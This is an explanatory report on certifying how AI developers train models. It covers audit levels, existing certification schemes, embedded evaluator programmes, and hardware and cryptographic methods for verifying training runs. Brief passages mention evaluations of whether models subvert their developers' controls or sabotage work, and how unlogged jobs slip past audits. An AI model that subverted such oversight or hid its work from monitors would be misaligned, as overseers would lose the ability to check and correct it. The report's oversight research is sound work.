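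The levels are a proposal, and the lists of what an audit at each level can detect are expert judgements. Nobody has tested those judgements by planting errors at a developer and counting how many an AAL-2 team finds. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would be a good start.

### Firm D at two levels

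Suppose Firm D first buys an AAL-1 audit lasting three weeks. The auditors test the four checkpoints and the final model with their own questions, read the policies and speak to a few senior people. They can report that they found no sign of the dangerous abilities named in claim 3. But they rely on Firm D's documents to tell whether it ran its own tests during training, and they have only its written statements about the amount of computing, the list of datasets and the treatment of the model's reasoning. They have not confirmed that the hospital is getting the audited model. The hospital has indirectly paid for a better product test, which is useful but falls well short of a process certificate.

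An AAL-2 audit lasting six months would give the hospital more.

- **Claim 1 (computing used).** The auditors compare the training logs with the computing records. A hidden run could still escape them.
- **Claim 2 (only the listed datasets).** They can search samples of the data for patient records, which is more than the claim itself promises. They cannot establish "only".
- **Claim 3 (tests at four checkpoints).** They repeat some of the tests, and confirm from decision records and interviews that a bad result caused the six-week delay.
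- **Claim 4 (graders did not see the reasoning).** They sample what the graders received.
- **Claim 5 (deployed weights are the audited weights).** They compare statistical patterns in the two models' output. This is weaker than matching fingerprints, but it does not depend on Firm D's own records.

The certifier could sign claims 3 and 5, and could sign claim 4 if it stated a percentage. For claims 1 and 2, the certifier should add "according to records that Firm D supplied". A certificate was worth up to $2 million to Firm D on one sale, so the firm could afford AAL-2 with a single customer but would need many customers to afford AAL-3.

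### Certificates already on sale

Firm D can't yet buy a certificate with a stated assurance level, but it can buy, or will soon be able to use, the following.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | How often | Does it cover a particular model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | Two-stage audit, then at least yearly, with renewal every three years | No |
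| SOC 2 Type II | Security and related controls at a service company | One report for each stated period, usually every year | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Controls yearly, technical tests at least quarterly | It covers the agent, but not how anyone trained the model inside |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The quality management system and one AI system's technical documentation | Before sale, then periodic audits | Yes, as part of that AI system |

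ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an "AI management system". In practice, this means policies, assigned responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. According to ISO, the standard suits any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. Firm D could therefore hold one certificate while training ten models, and so could a hospital consultancy that trains none.

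DQS, a certification body, describes certification as a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. A companion standard sets requirements for the certification bodies themselves (ISO, 2025), and the iTeh catalogue entry lists rules on audit time, recertification and suspension. None of this requires anyone to open a training log for a named model, though an auditor might sample one to see whether staff follow a procedure. A developer can also borrow from the standard without a certificate. OpenAI, for instance, describes its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "informed by" ISO 42001 among other standards, which does not mean it has passed an audit.

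**SOC 2** comes from the American accountants' professional body, and business software buyers routinely ask for it. An accountant tests the company's controls on security and, if the company wishes, on availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. According to the software vendor Fini, a Type II report requires the controls to work over a review period, not just on one day. A SOC 2 report could show the hospital that Firm D limits who can replace the model's weights, which helps with claim 5, but it would not cover what Firm D trained the model on.

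**AIUC-1** is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Its owner, the AI Underwriting Company, also works on insurance for AI. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, certification "combin[es] adversarial testing with structured audit". Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, reports that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can pass. The standard has 51 requirements, according to a vendor's listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* reports that a company with its governance already in order may need only 5 to 10 weeks. Most of these descriptions come from firms that sell the service, so they should be read with some caution.

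Of the three private schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying a product the hospital would use. But if another company built a hospital assistant on Firm D's model and had it certified, the tests would cover the assistant's behaviour and the controls around it. Neither Firm D nor its careless competitor would have to show how it trained its model.

The EU AI Act comes closest to certifying a process by law. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an assessor designated by a national authority) examines the developer's quality management system, which must cover design, data management and testing. It also examines the technical documentation for the specific AI system. It can demand the training and test data where it needs them and, if all other checks are insufficient, the trained model with its parameters.

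Few developers will have to use this route. It mainly applies to biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and even there developers can often assess their own systems if they fully apply the official European standards. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, developers do their own assessments. AI in products that already need approval, such as medical devices, largely follows the product's approval procedure. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

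ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, as reflected in its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Adoption alone does not make an ISO certificate proof of compliance with the Act.

### What developers have let outsiders see

Evaluators of the leading developers have had much less access than an AAL-2 audit needs, though this changed quickly in 2026. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with outside testers from the American and British government AI institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of that year had only an ordinary user's access, and few of the rest could look inside a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models,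 which leaves out how a company makes its decisions.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, then gained more access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which of their evidence METR disclosed but had no other editorial control over the report.

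Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In May, METR published a critical review of another Anthropic document. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and wording. The review is a useful precedent because it shows that an evaluator can publish criticism of a developer it depends on for access.

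On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Nine days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

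Despite their promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, was close to what Amodei had promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. The evaluators cannot ordinarily see customer data, legally privileged messages or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their publications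 and can demand cuts only in a few categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly.

No other evaluator has such terms yet. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and that those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had earlier named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against this sort of tie in an open letter.

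OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to process certificates because it includes a claim about training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will ask whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

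Apollo can see training data, code, some training records and intermediate versions of models. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that this access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

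In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, that METR's covers a single large training run, and that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He seems right about the promise. For a process certificate, though, a narrow question with good access to the logs may be more useful than unrestricted access to the building for a short time. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI chose the interviewees, because inspectors use interviews to learn about records they haven't been shown.

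Staff also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them publicly said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, engineers who have read about the case may be careful about what they tell an inspector.

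On the AAL scale, METR's access at Anthropic looks like AAL-2 or slightly better. It falls short of AAL-3, which would include access to the architecture and the authority to examine anything. Apollo's access at OpenAI is perhaps AAL-2 for a few questions.

### Who could do the work

Many people can audit a management system. BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV all offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification and have long experience with other standards. Far fewer people can read a training log and notice that a grader received the wrong input. CNBC describes these specialists as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits.

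If an AAL-2 audit took six people six months, auditing ten developers once a year would take 30 full-time specialists. Six people may be too few even for one developer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

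Former employees of the developers are the obvious recruits, but many of them hold shares in the companies they would inspect. Brundage and colleagues would let them take small technical roles if they disclose the shares, and would train academics for some of the other roles. They also worry that the risk of lawsuits will deter auditors. An audit firm is usually much poorer than the developer it inspects, so it may reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, which most need inspecting. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, provided that the auditor and developer don't both escape liability for the same harm.

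## Gathering evidence by machine

Even after six months at Firm D, the inspectors could sign claims 1 and 2 (the amount of computing and the list of datasets) only "according to records that Firm D supplied". The Future of Life Institute points out that the same code and data can produce different weights each time, so the inspectors could not check the records by training the model again and comparing the results. Retraining would also be expensive. Instead, a computer could make records during the training that Firm D cannot change later.

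Machines can gather this evidence in several ways. Methods that require the hospital to trust fewer people and companies generally cost more and have worked only on smaller models.

### Signed records

The cheapest method is the signed record described earlier, which links the fingerprints of the training program and data to the fingerprint of the finished weights. Before the training job runs, the computer also fingerprints its own software so that a checker can tell whether anyone has modified it.

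In 2024 the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated this with a system called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have. As the server starts, the TPM stores fingerprints of critical files, including the firmware and the program that loads the operating system. AICert then adds fingerprints of the training procedure, the data and the final weights.

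The hospital would have to trust the TPM. It would also have to trust Microsoft, because the demonstration used virtual TPMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Somebody would still have to read the software, since a matching fingerprint shows only that the software is unchanged. AICert handled fine-tuning but not training from scratch, and no third party had audited it. It worked only with data publicly available online, so Firm D could not have used it for a model trained on confidential medical text.

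*AIBoMGen*, from Ghent University, needs no special hardware because a neutral platform does the training. Firm D would upload a model, a dataset and settings, but could not log in to the machine or run its own code there. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, fingerprints every file and signs the record.

On a computer with a single gaming graphics card, the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds to make, however long the training lasted. That was 3% of a 13-second job and under 0.2% of one lasting nearly four minutes. Larger files would take longer. Firm D's 15 trillion tokens would be about 60 terabytes of text, and one processor working at a gigabyte a second would take 17 hours to fingerprint them, which is still trivial next to months of training.

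The main drawback of *AIBoMGen* is that it runs only a few approved workflows, which sort items into classes or predict numbers from tables and images, so Firm D could not use it to train a language model. The hospital also has to trust whoever runs the platform and guards its one signing key. The Ghent researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, which would make the operator easier to trust. They also accept that harmful data in a valid format would get through, and the platform would then sign an accurate record of a badly trained model.

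### Trusted hardware

A hospital that does not want to rely on a platform's staff can rely on a chip manufacturer instead. The protected part of a chip is usually called a trusted execution environment or enclave. Its signature does not show whether the data are good. For example, if a program fetches a weather report from a website, the certificate can show which website it used, but not whether the report was correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

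O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that measure their own computing. To certify the amount, each chip needs a meter, which counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a pair of keys, one private and one public. The chip signs the reading with its private key, and an auditor uses the public key, shared before any measurement starts, to confirm which chip the reading came from.

Attestation is fairly simple for one chip, but Firm D's 4.7 million chip-hours over three months imply about 2,000 chips running continuously and passing data to each other. Nvidia's H100 has hardware to encrypt the traffic between a chip and its host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues thought that protecting a group of chips would probably also require encrypting the links between them. In 2025 they listed attestation across many machines as an open research question.

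Determined attackers also get into enclaves. *AIBoMGen* cites a history of weaknesses in Intel's enclaves that let an attacker learn secrets indirectly, for instance from how long a computation takes. If somebody extracted the signing key from one of Firm D's chips, every record signed with that key would be in doubt, and the certifier might have to withdraw certificates that relied on those records.

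Enclaves are also useful for testing, because Firm D doesn't want the certifier to copy its weights and the certifier doesn't want Firm D to learn its test questions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest running evaluations inside an enclave so that neither the model nor sensitive data leaks out. Firm D and the certifier would first read and agree on a short test program. Each would then encrypt its secrets so that only the enclave could decrypt them. The enclave would check the fingerprint of the weights, run the test, erase both sets of secrets and sign the score.

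The disadvantage is that the certifier sees the score but not the answers, and testers learn a lot from reading strange answers. Firm D also cannot object to a badly worded question it has never seen. To fix both problems, the two sides could give up a little secrecy and agree to release a small random sample of questions and answers.

Cryptography can do part of this job without a special chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then runs the model on those texts and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score.

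Liang and colleagues estimate that making a proof on a single Nvidia A100 chip takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They got these figures by timing the main parts of the calculation separately, on artificial inputs, and adding up the results for one text of 512 tokens. At that rate, making proofs for a thousand such texts would take about 36 hours with the largest model, which seems bearable.

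Firm D's certifier faces two problems. Firm D sees the questions once it has committed to the weights, so the certifier needs new questions every time. The proof also concerns a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, and the copy's fingerprint would not match that of the model the hospital uses. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but they say clearly that it certifies a result of training and not how the developer achieved it.

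### Recomputing the training

A proof of training in the stricter sense lets an outsider check that the weights came from the stated procedure and data. The oldest method uses saved checkpoints. Firm D saves the model every thousand steps (a step is one update of the weights) and records which data it used in between. An auditor picks an interval, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the thousand steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Researchers called this proof-of-learning, and a later variant, proof-of-training-data, concentrates on the dataset. Other researchers forged proofs under the early proof-of-learning schemes.

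Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. If it starts from 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the answer is 1.00. AI chips do many additions at once and finish them in varying order, and over thousands of steps the differences can grow. An auditor can accept results that nearly match, which leaves some room for cheating, or can insist on a setup that gives identical results every time.

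*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) takes the stricter approach. In one of its small comparisons, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. Recomputing a stretch of training therefore takes slightly longer than the original did, but an auditor would normally check only a sample. The auditor also has to hold the data and be someone both sides trust. If Firm D and the hospital can agree on such an auditor, this is probably the best value of the methods that examine the training itself.

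### Proofs that hide the data

Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for a trusted auditor. Firm D would prove mathematically that each update of the weights followed from the previous weights and the committed data, without revealing the weights or the data. The best-known system is Kaizen, presented by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). According to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), Kaizen is 24 times faster than general-purpose methods, and its proofs do not get larger or take longer to check as the number of updates grows.

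The time needed to make the proof does grow. Liang and colleagues collected figures on the computing resources that Kaizen and some other systems need. *zkDL* (2023) reports a much faster system. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes VeriLoRA, which works on a far larger model but covers only a light form of fine-tuning.

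| System | Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour to make the commitment |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per update |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per update |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under a second per update |
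| VeriLoRA | Language model, light fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 4 minutes for one update |

The table covers different networks on different hardware, so its figures are not directly comparable, but they are discouraging for Firm D. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has 50,000 training images. One pass through them in batches of 16 takes 3,125 updates, and Kaizen would need about 32 days to prove them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that recomputation by an auditor was about 220 times more efficient per update on a similar network.

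Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the overhead of proving how a leading model was trained would be about 500,000 times the cost of training it. They also object that these systems don't prove the calculation the chips performed. The cryptography needs exact whole-number arithmetic, so developers first convert the model, and the proof applies to the converted version.

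### A plan for the largest models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to cut the cost to 2 to 10% of the training budget. The main saving comes from proving only small random pieces of the run. At Firm D, the plan would work as follows.

Firm D first makes its training exactly repeatable. It then publishes a fingerprint of its training specification (a full description of one training step), its dataset and its starting weights, but keeps the specification itself secret. It builds the dataset's fingerprint as a tree of smaller fingerprints, so it can later show that one document was in the dataset without revealing the others.

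During training, the chips fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. Firm D publishes these fingerprints in a chain, where each link depends on the one before, so the firm can't go back and change a fingerprint. Meanwhile, the auditor's device, attached to the cables between the servers, separately fingerprints the traffic. Without this device, Firm D could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a training run that never happened.

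The auditor then issues challenges. At the start, it picks random documents from the dataset, and Firm D must run one real training step on them and prove it did so correctly. Later, the auditor picks a step and a part of the calculation. Firm D reloads the weights, repeats that step and proves that the result matches its own published fingerprints and, where the data crossed a cable, the auditor's fingerprints too. The proof can also include a running total, such as the number of operations so far, and show that it is still under a promised limit.

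Each challenge checks 4,605 entries from a table that may have many millions. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. That chance rises to about 1% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and to 63% if 0.01% are wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how small a change could still benefit a cheater.

They estimate the costs for a run like that of Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, on a budget of $100 million.

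| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the training repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Fingerprinting during training | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proving one complete step (7 hours on 1,024 chips) | $14,000 |
| A full programme of about 10,600 challenges, mostly small | $326,000 |
| Checking only that computing stayed under a limit | $15,000–25,000 |

A complete step takes about a second to run, so proving one is still extremely slow. The plan is feasible only because the auditor asks for ten such proofs out of 100,000 steps. Firm D would also have to keep the weights from recent steps in case of a challenge, at 810 gigabytes a step for a model of this size.

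Most of these figures are calculations. The one that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured is the slowdown from making training repeatable, which was 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. That test divided the work between chips in the easiest way. A common alternative, which splits each layer across several chips, has no efficient repeatable version yet.

The plan does not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or the "mixture-of-experts" models that many leading developers now favour, which use only part of the network for each token. It depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the half of a training step that works out how to change the weights, in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the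 whole scheme. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working system could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for purpose-built chips. "Is possible" in their title looks optimistic, but they have identified specific problems to work on.

Hardware errors also make fraud harder to identify. Chips occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error, and this might happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. An auditor who treated every such error as fraud would accuse honest developers, but excusing them all would let dishonest developers pass off fraud as hardware error.

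Some hardware for this kind of checking now exists. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines recomputation with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It gives no results, so the pilot shows only that work is under way. Results from a testbed that Amodo describes at Lucid Computing, a startup, would be more useful than another cost estimate. A government-funded team there attacks verification methods on racks of H100 servers and publishes what it finds, including the failures.

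### A spot check, and the job that was not in the log

Suppose Firm D's log lists 200 training jobs for the hospital model and Firm D misreported four of them. The certifier recomputes 50 jobs, chosen at random after Firm D has committed to the log. The chance of missing all four is

150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 ≈ 0.31,

so the certifier has about a 69% chance of catching at least one. Recomputing 100 jobs would raise this to 94% for twice the work.

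The certifier could save money by repeating only part of each job, but it would then catch fewer problems. If a misreported job has 100 intervals between checkpoints and Firm D used patient records in five of them, repeating one random interval finds the problem 5% of the time. The certifier should also always include the last few jobs in its checks, because they affect the finished model most directly.

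Like the inspector with her list of runs, the certifier cannot pick a job that Firm D left out. If Firm D ran 201 jobs and listed 200, the certifier could recompute every job on the list and still miss the other one. Stronger cryptography does not help, because signatures and proofs apply only to jobs that somebody entered. The certifier therefore can't calculate the certificate's **coverage**, the share of the relevant development work it includes, without knowing how many jobs there were.

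Fingerprints of the weights can reveal one important type of hidden job, an unlogged job that changes the model between two logged ones. If every record includes the fingerprints from before and after the job, the fingerprint after job 57 should match the one before job 58. An unlogged job that changed the model in between would cause a mismatch. Firm D also has to show that its starting weights did not come from another company's trained model. It can generate them from a published random number, so that anyone can confirm their origin.

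But a job can affect the model without touching its weights. Suppose Firm D uses unmonitored chips to train a second model on patient records, has that model write a million "synthetic clinical notes", and lists the notes as one of its 14 datasets. The chain is unbroken and every signature is valid, yet information from those records may have reached the hospital's model. Failed experiments are a milder example. They leave no trace in the final weights, but a certifier might want to know that Firm D trained nine other versions and kept the one that passed the safety tests.

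To find these jobs, the certifier has to account for the chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss two ways to build this into the hardware. Manufacturers could sell chips in sealed groups that exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Or each chip could identify the chips it connects to and block connections beyond an authorised number. In both cases, a few compromised devices could pass averaged weight updates between groups that are supposed to be separate. Better methods for training over slow connections would also weaken the limits.

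The network taps in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan can count the steps in a run and reveal any that the developer did not declare, but only on the cables where the auditor installed them. They record nothing inside a server or in a building the auditor does not know about.

Coverage therefore depends partly on inspectors, who can check invoices and electricity bills and talk to people who know about any undisclosed building. In the meantime, the certifier can state the certificate's limits. It can support the claim "We verified 200 jobs on these 2,000 chips between March and June", but not "we verified the development of this model".

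### Which of the five claims a machine can settle

Claim 5, that the deployed weights are the audited ones, is easiest to check if the hospital runs the model on its own computers. It can then compare the file's fingerprint with that of the audited version. Many customers instead send their questions to the developer's servers and never hold the file, so they need the server to attest to the model it is running. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial production. That count assumes that the deployer, whoever runs the model, cooperates. A dishonest deployer might lie about which model it is running or interfere with the attestation, and Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a powerful state. These are mostly one person's judgements (a second rater checked seven), but a hospital buying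 from an ordinary company can probably rely on attestation for this claim.

Machines can also gather evidence for Claim 1, that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, because chips can count operations and large understatements are easy to detect. If Firm D secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, a random check of one batch would have a 50% chance of finding undeclared data, and seven checks would have a 99% chance. Verifying the count still requires an inventory of chips and proof that Firm D started from random weights.

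Claim 2 is that Firm D used only the 14 listed datasets. Machine checks can show that the training drew on the committed data, but how well they can show that it used nothing else depends on the amount of undeclared data. By the same formula, if Firm D added patient records equal to a thousandth of its declared data, the auditor would need about 4,600 checks for the same confidence. Under the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer could also prove that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data. This could give the hospital some evidence about patient records, subject to the classifier's mistakes, but the classifier would probably miss the second model's synthetic notes.

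Part of Claim 3 is that named tests ran at four checkpoints. An enclave can sign the score for each checkpoint, and a published commitment can establish when the checkpoint existed. No chip recorded why Firm D's managers postponed the release by six weeks, so that part of the claim still rests on meeting minutes and interviews.

Claim 4, that automated graders did not see the model's written reasoning, is the hardest to verify. To repeat the reinforcement learning, an auditor needs the random numbers used to generate each of the model's attempts and a committed copy of every grader. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a simple program can grade, such as coding problems with pass-or-fail tests. Under that approach, Firm D would have to wait because it uses AI models as graders.

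In the meantime, Firm D could offer a signed record of the training program, including the part that removes the reasoning before a grader receives the answer. But the exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly software accidents. A signed record of those training runs would have been valid and would have attested to the faulty program, so someone still has to read the code to find the mistake.

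## Deciding who may issue certificates

A hospital that cannot judge Firm D's training code also cannot judge the people who review it. Suppose two companies offer to certify Firm D's five claims. One samples 3,000 training episodes and recomputes 50 jobs. The other reads Firm D's policies and interviews its head of marketing. Both issue certificates. If the hospital cannot tell which company is more thorough, Firm D has little reason to pay for the better review, and Akerlof's problem arises among certifiers instead of developers.

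A country can let anyone issue certificates, let a private accreditation body decide who is fit to issue them, license several competing private bodies, or give the job to a public agency.

### From no licence to a public agency

No licensing system exists yet for AI process certificates, so anyone may issue one. This has an advantage, because a hastily written licensing rule might exclude some of the few groups that can do the work, or keep new ones out. Established certifiers also have reputations to protect, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic probably makes its favourable findings more believable. But a hospital that relies on a certificate may not learn for years that it was wrong, and a new certifier with no reputation loses little by being careless.

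In private accreditation, a non-government body checks the certifiers, as with Sensiba's provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor. Such schemes can start without a legislature and work across borders, but a lot depends on who runs them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes two schemes that clothing retailers set up after a factory fire and a factory collapse in Bangladesh. American retailers such as Gap wrote safety standards into their supply contracts and had factories inspected. European retailers such as H&M went further and let outside arbitrators enforce their commitments, under a board that included trade unionists and had a chair from the International Labour Organization. The European scheme shows that private oversight can be enforceable, but it had the backing of large buyers, and one hospital has much less influence over Firm D than H&M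 has over a shirt factory.

A public agency would not need to win Firm D's business, and the law could let it demand documents. Voters could also hold somebody responsible for its mistakes. Clark and Hadfield consider the lack of this political accountability the critical weakness of self-regulation, but they object to relying on agencies because governments are slow and short of money. They note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) also thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and sees political as well as practical problems with one.

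These arguments are stronger against an agency that has to invent every test than against one that applies existing tests. The American and British government AI institutes have already tested OpenAI's models, so civil servants can do the work. But an agency that paid government salaries would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

The compromise in most current proposals is to license several private bodies. The government decides who may certify, and private firms pay the salaries and devise the methods.

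### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield developed the fullest theory of this compromise. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper and is now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor who works on new kinds of legal and regulatory systems. They call the arrangement a regulatory market. Applied to Firm D, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. For medical models, it might be no more than one dangerous answer about dosage in every 100,000.
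2. The government licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each has its own way of getting developers to the outcome. One might inspect training data, while another monitors the model in use.
3. The government requires Firm D to buy regulatory services from one of them. Firm D picks a regulator, perhaps because it is cheap or disrupts the engineers least, and signs a contract to follow its rules.
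4. The government supervises the private regulators and the market they compete in.

A private regulator in this scheme does more than a certifier, because it writes rules for Firm D and also checks that the firm follows them. The scheme also differs from self-regulation, in which the industry would choose the outcome itself. Clark and Hadfield use the example of commercial drones, where the government wants to limit attacks that fool the drone's AI.

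A private regulator could use process certificates as one of its tools. This would have the advantage of testing whether careful processes produce safe systems. If systems from developers with process certificates gave as many dangerous answers as systems from developers without them, the regulators that relied on certificates would miss their targets and have to try something else.

However, somebody must be able to measure the outcome. If hospitals ask Firm D's model 3 million questions a year, the dosage limit allows 30 dangerous answers. A model twice as bad as the limit would give about 60, which is far too many to be chance. A regulator who reviewed enough answers would notice.

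Catastrophes are too rare to be a good measure of a private regulator. Suppose that a good regulator keeps each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% a year, and a bad one allows 1%. If each supervises ten developers for five years, the good one has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the bad one has a 61% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is good, and the government should not wait for a catastrophe to identify a bad one. It would have to set substitute outcomes, such as scores on safety tests or compliance with a training rule, and those bring back the problems of tests and rules.

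Clark and Hadfield discuss the risk that private regulators will collude with the companies they regulate or fall under their influence. They examine four existing arrangements and think two show the limits of the approach: credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. They draw more hopeful lessons from private certification of medical devices and from the approved regulators of British lawyers.

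### Two voluntary versions

Ball's proposal keeps the competing private bodies but makes joining one voluntary. Government would authorise and oversee these bodies, which would check that member developers met a heightened standard of care, meaning more caution than the law normally expects. In return, developers would get protection from tort liability (being sued for causing harm) when customers misuse their models.

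The protection would cover only misuse, such as a customer using a model to commit fraud. A nurse who asks Firm D's model an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer has not misused it, so Firm D could presumably still face a lawsuit over its most likely kind of accident. Ball would also leave civil rights and consumer protection laws unchanged, though he would let legislators add matters like algorithmic bias if they added matching legal protection.

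Ball would have the private body oversee the whole company, because developers change their models' weights almost weekly and a rule about "the model" soon goes out of date. He says such oversight should encourage tasks such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities. A process certificate could provide evidence of that work, but the work would be a small part of what his private bodies check.

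The voluntary design suits Ball's aim of letting different approaches to governance compete with one another and with existing law, but it also lets a careless developer stay out. Clark and Hadfield's scheme would cover that developer, but it would also force every other developer to pay.

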